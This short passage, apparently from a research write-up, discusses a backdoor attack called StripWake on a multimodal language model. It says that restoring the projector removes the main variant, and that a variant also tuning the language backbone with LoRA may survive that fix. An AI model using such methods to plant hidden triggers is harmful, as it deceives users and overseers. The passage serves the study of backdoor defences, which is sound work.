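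The main version of StripWake changes only the projector, so restoring the original projector would remove the backdoor. In another version, the attacker also trains the language backbone with LoRA, and the backdoor works about as well. Restoring only the projector might not remove the backdoor in that version.
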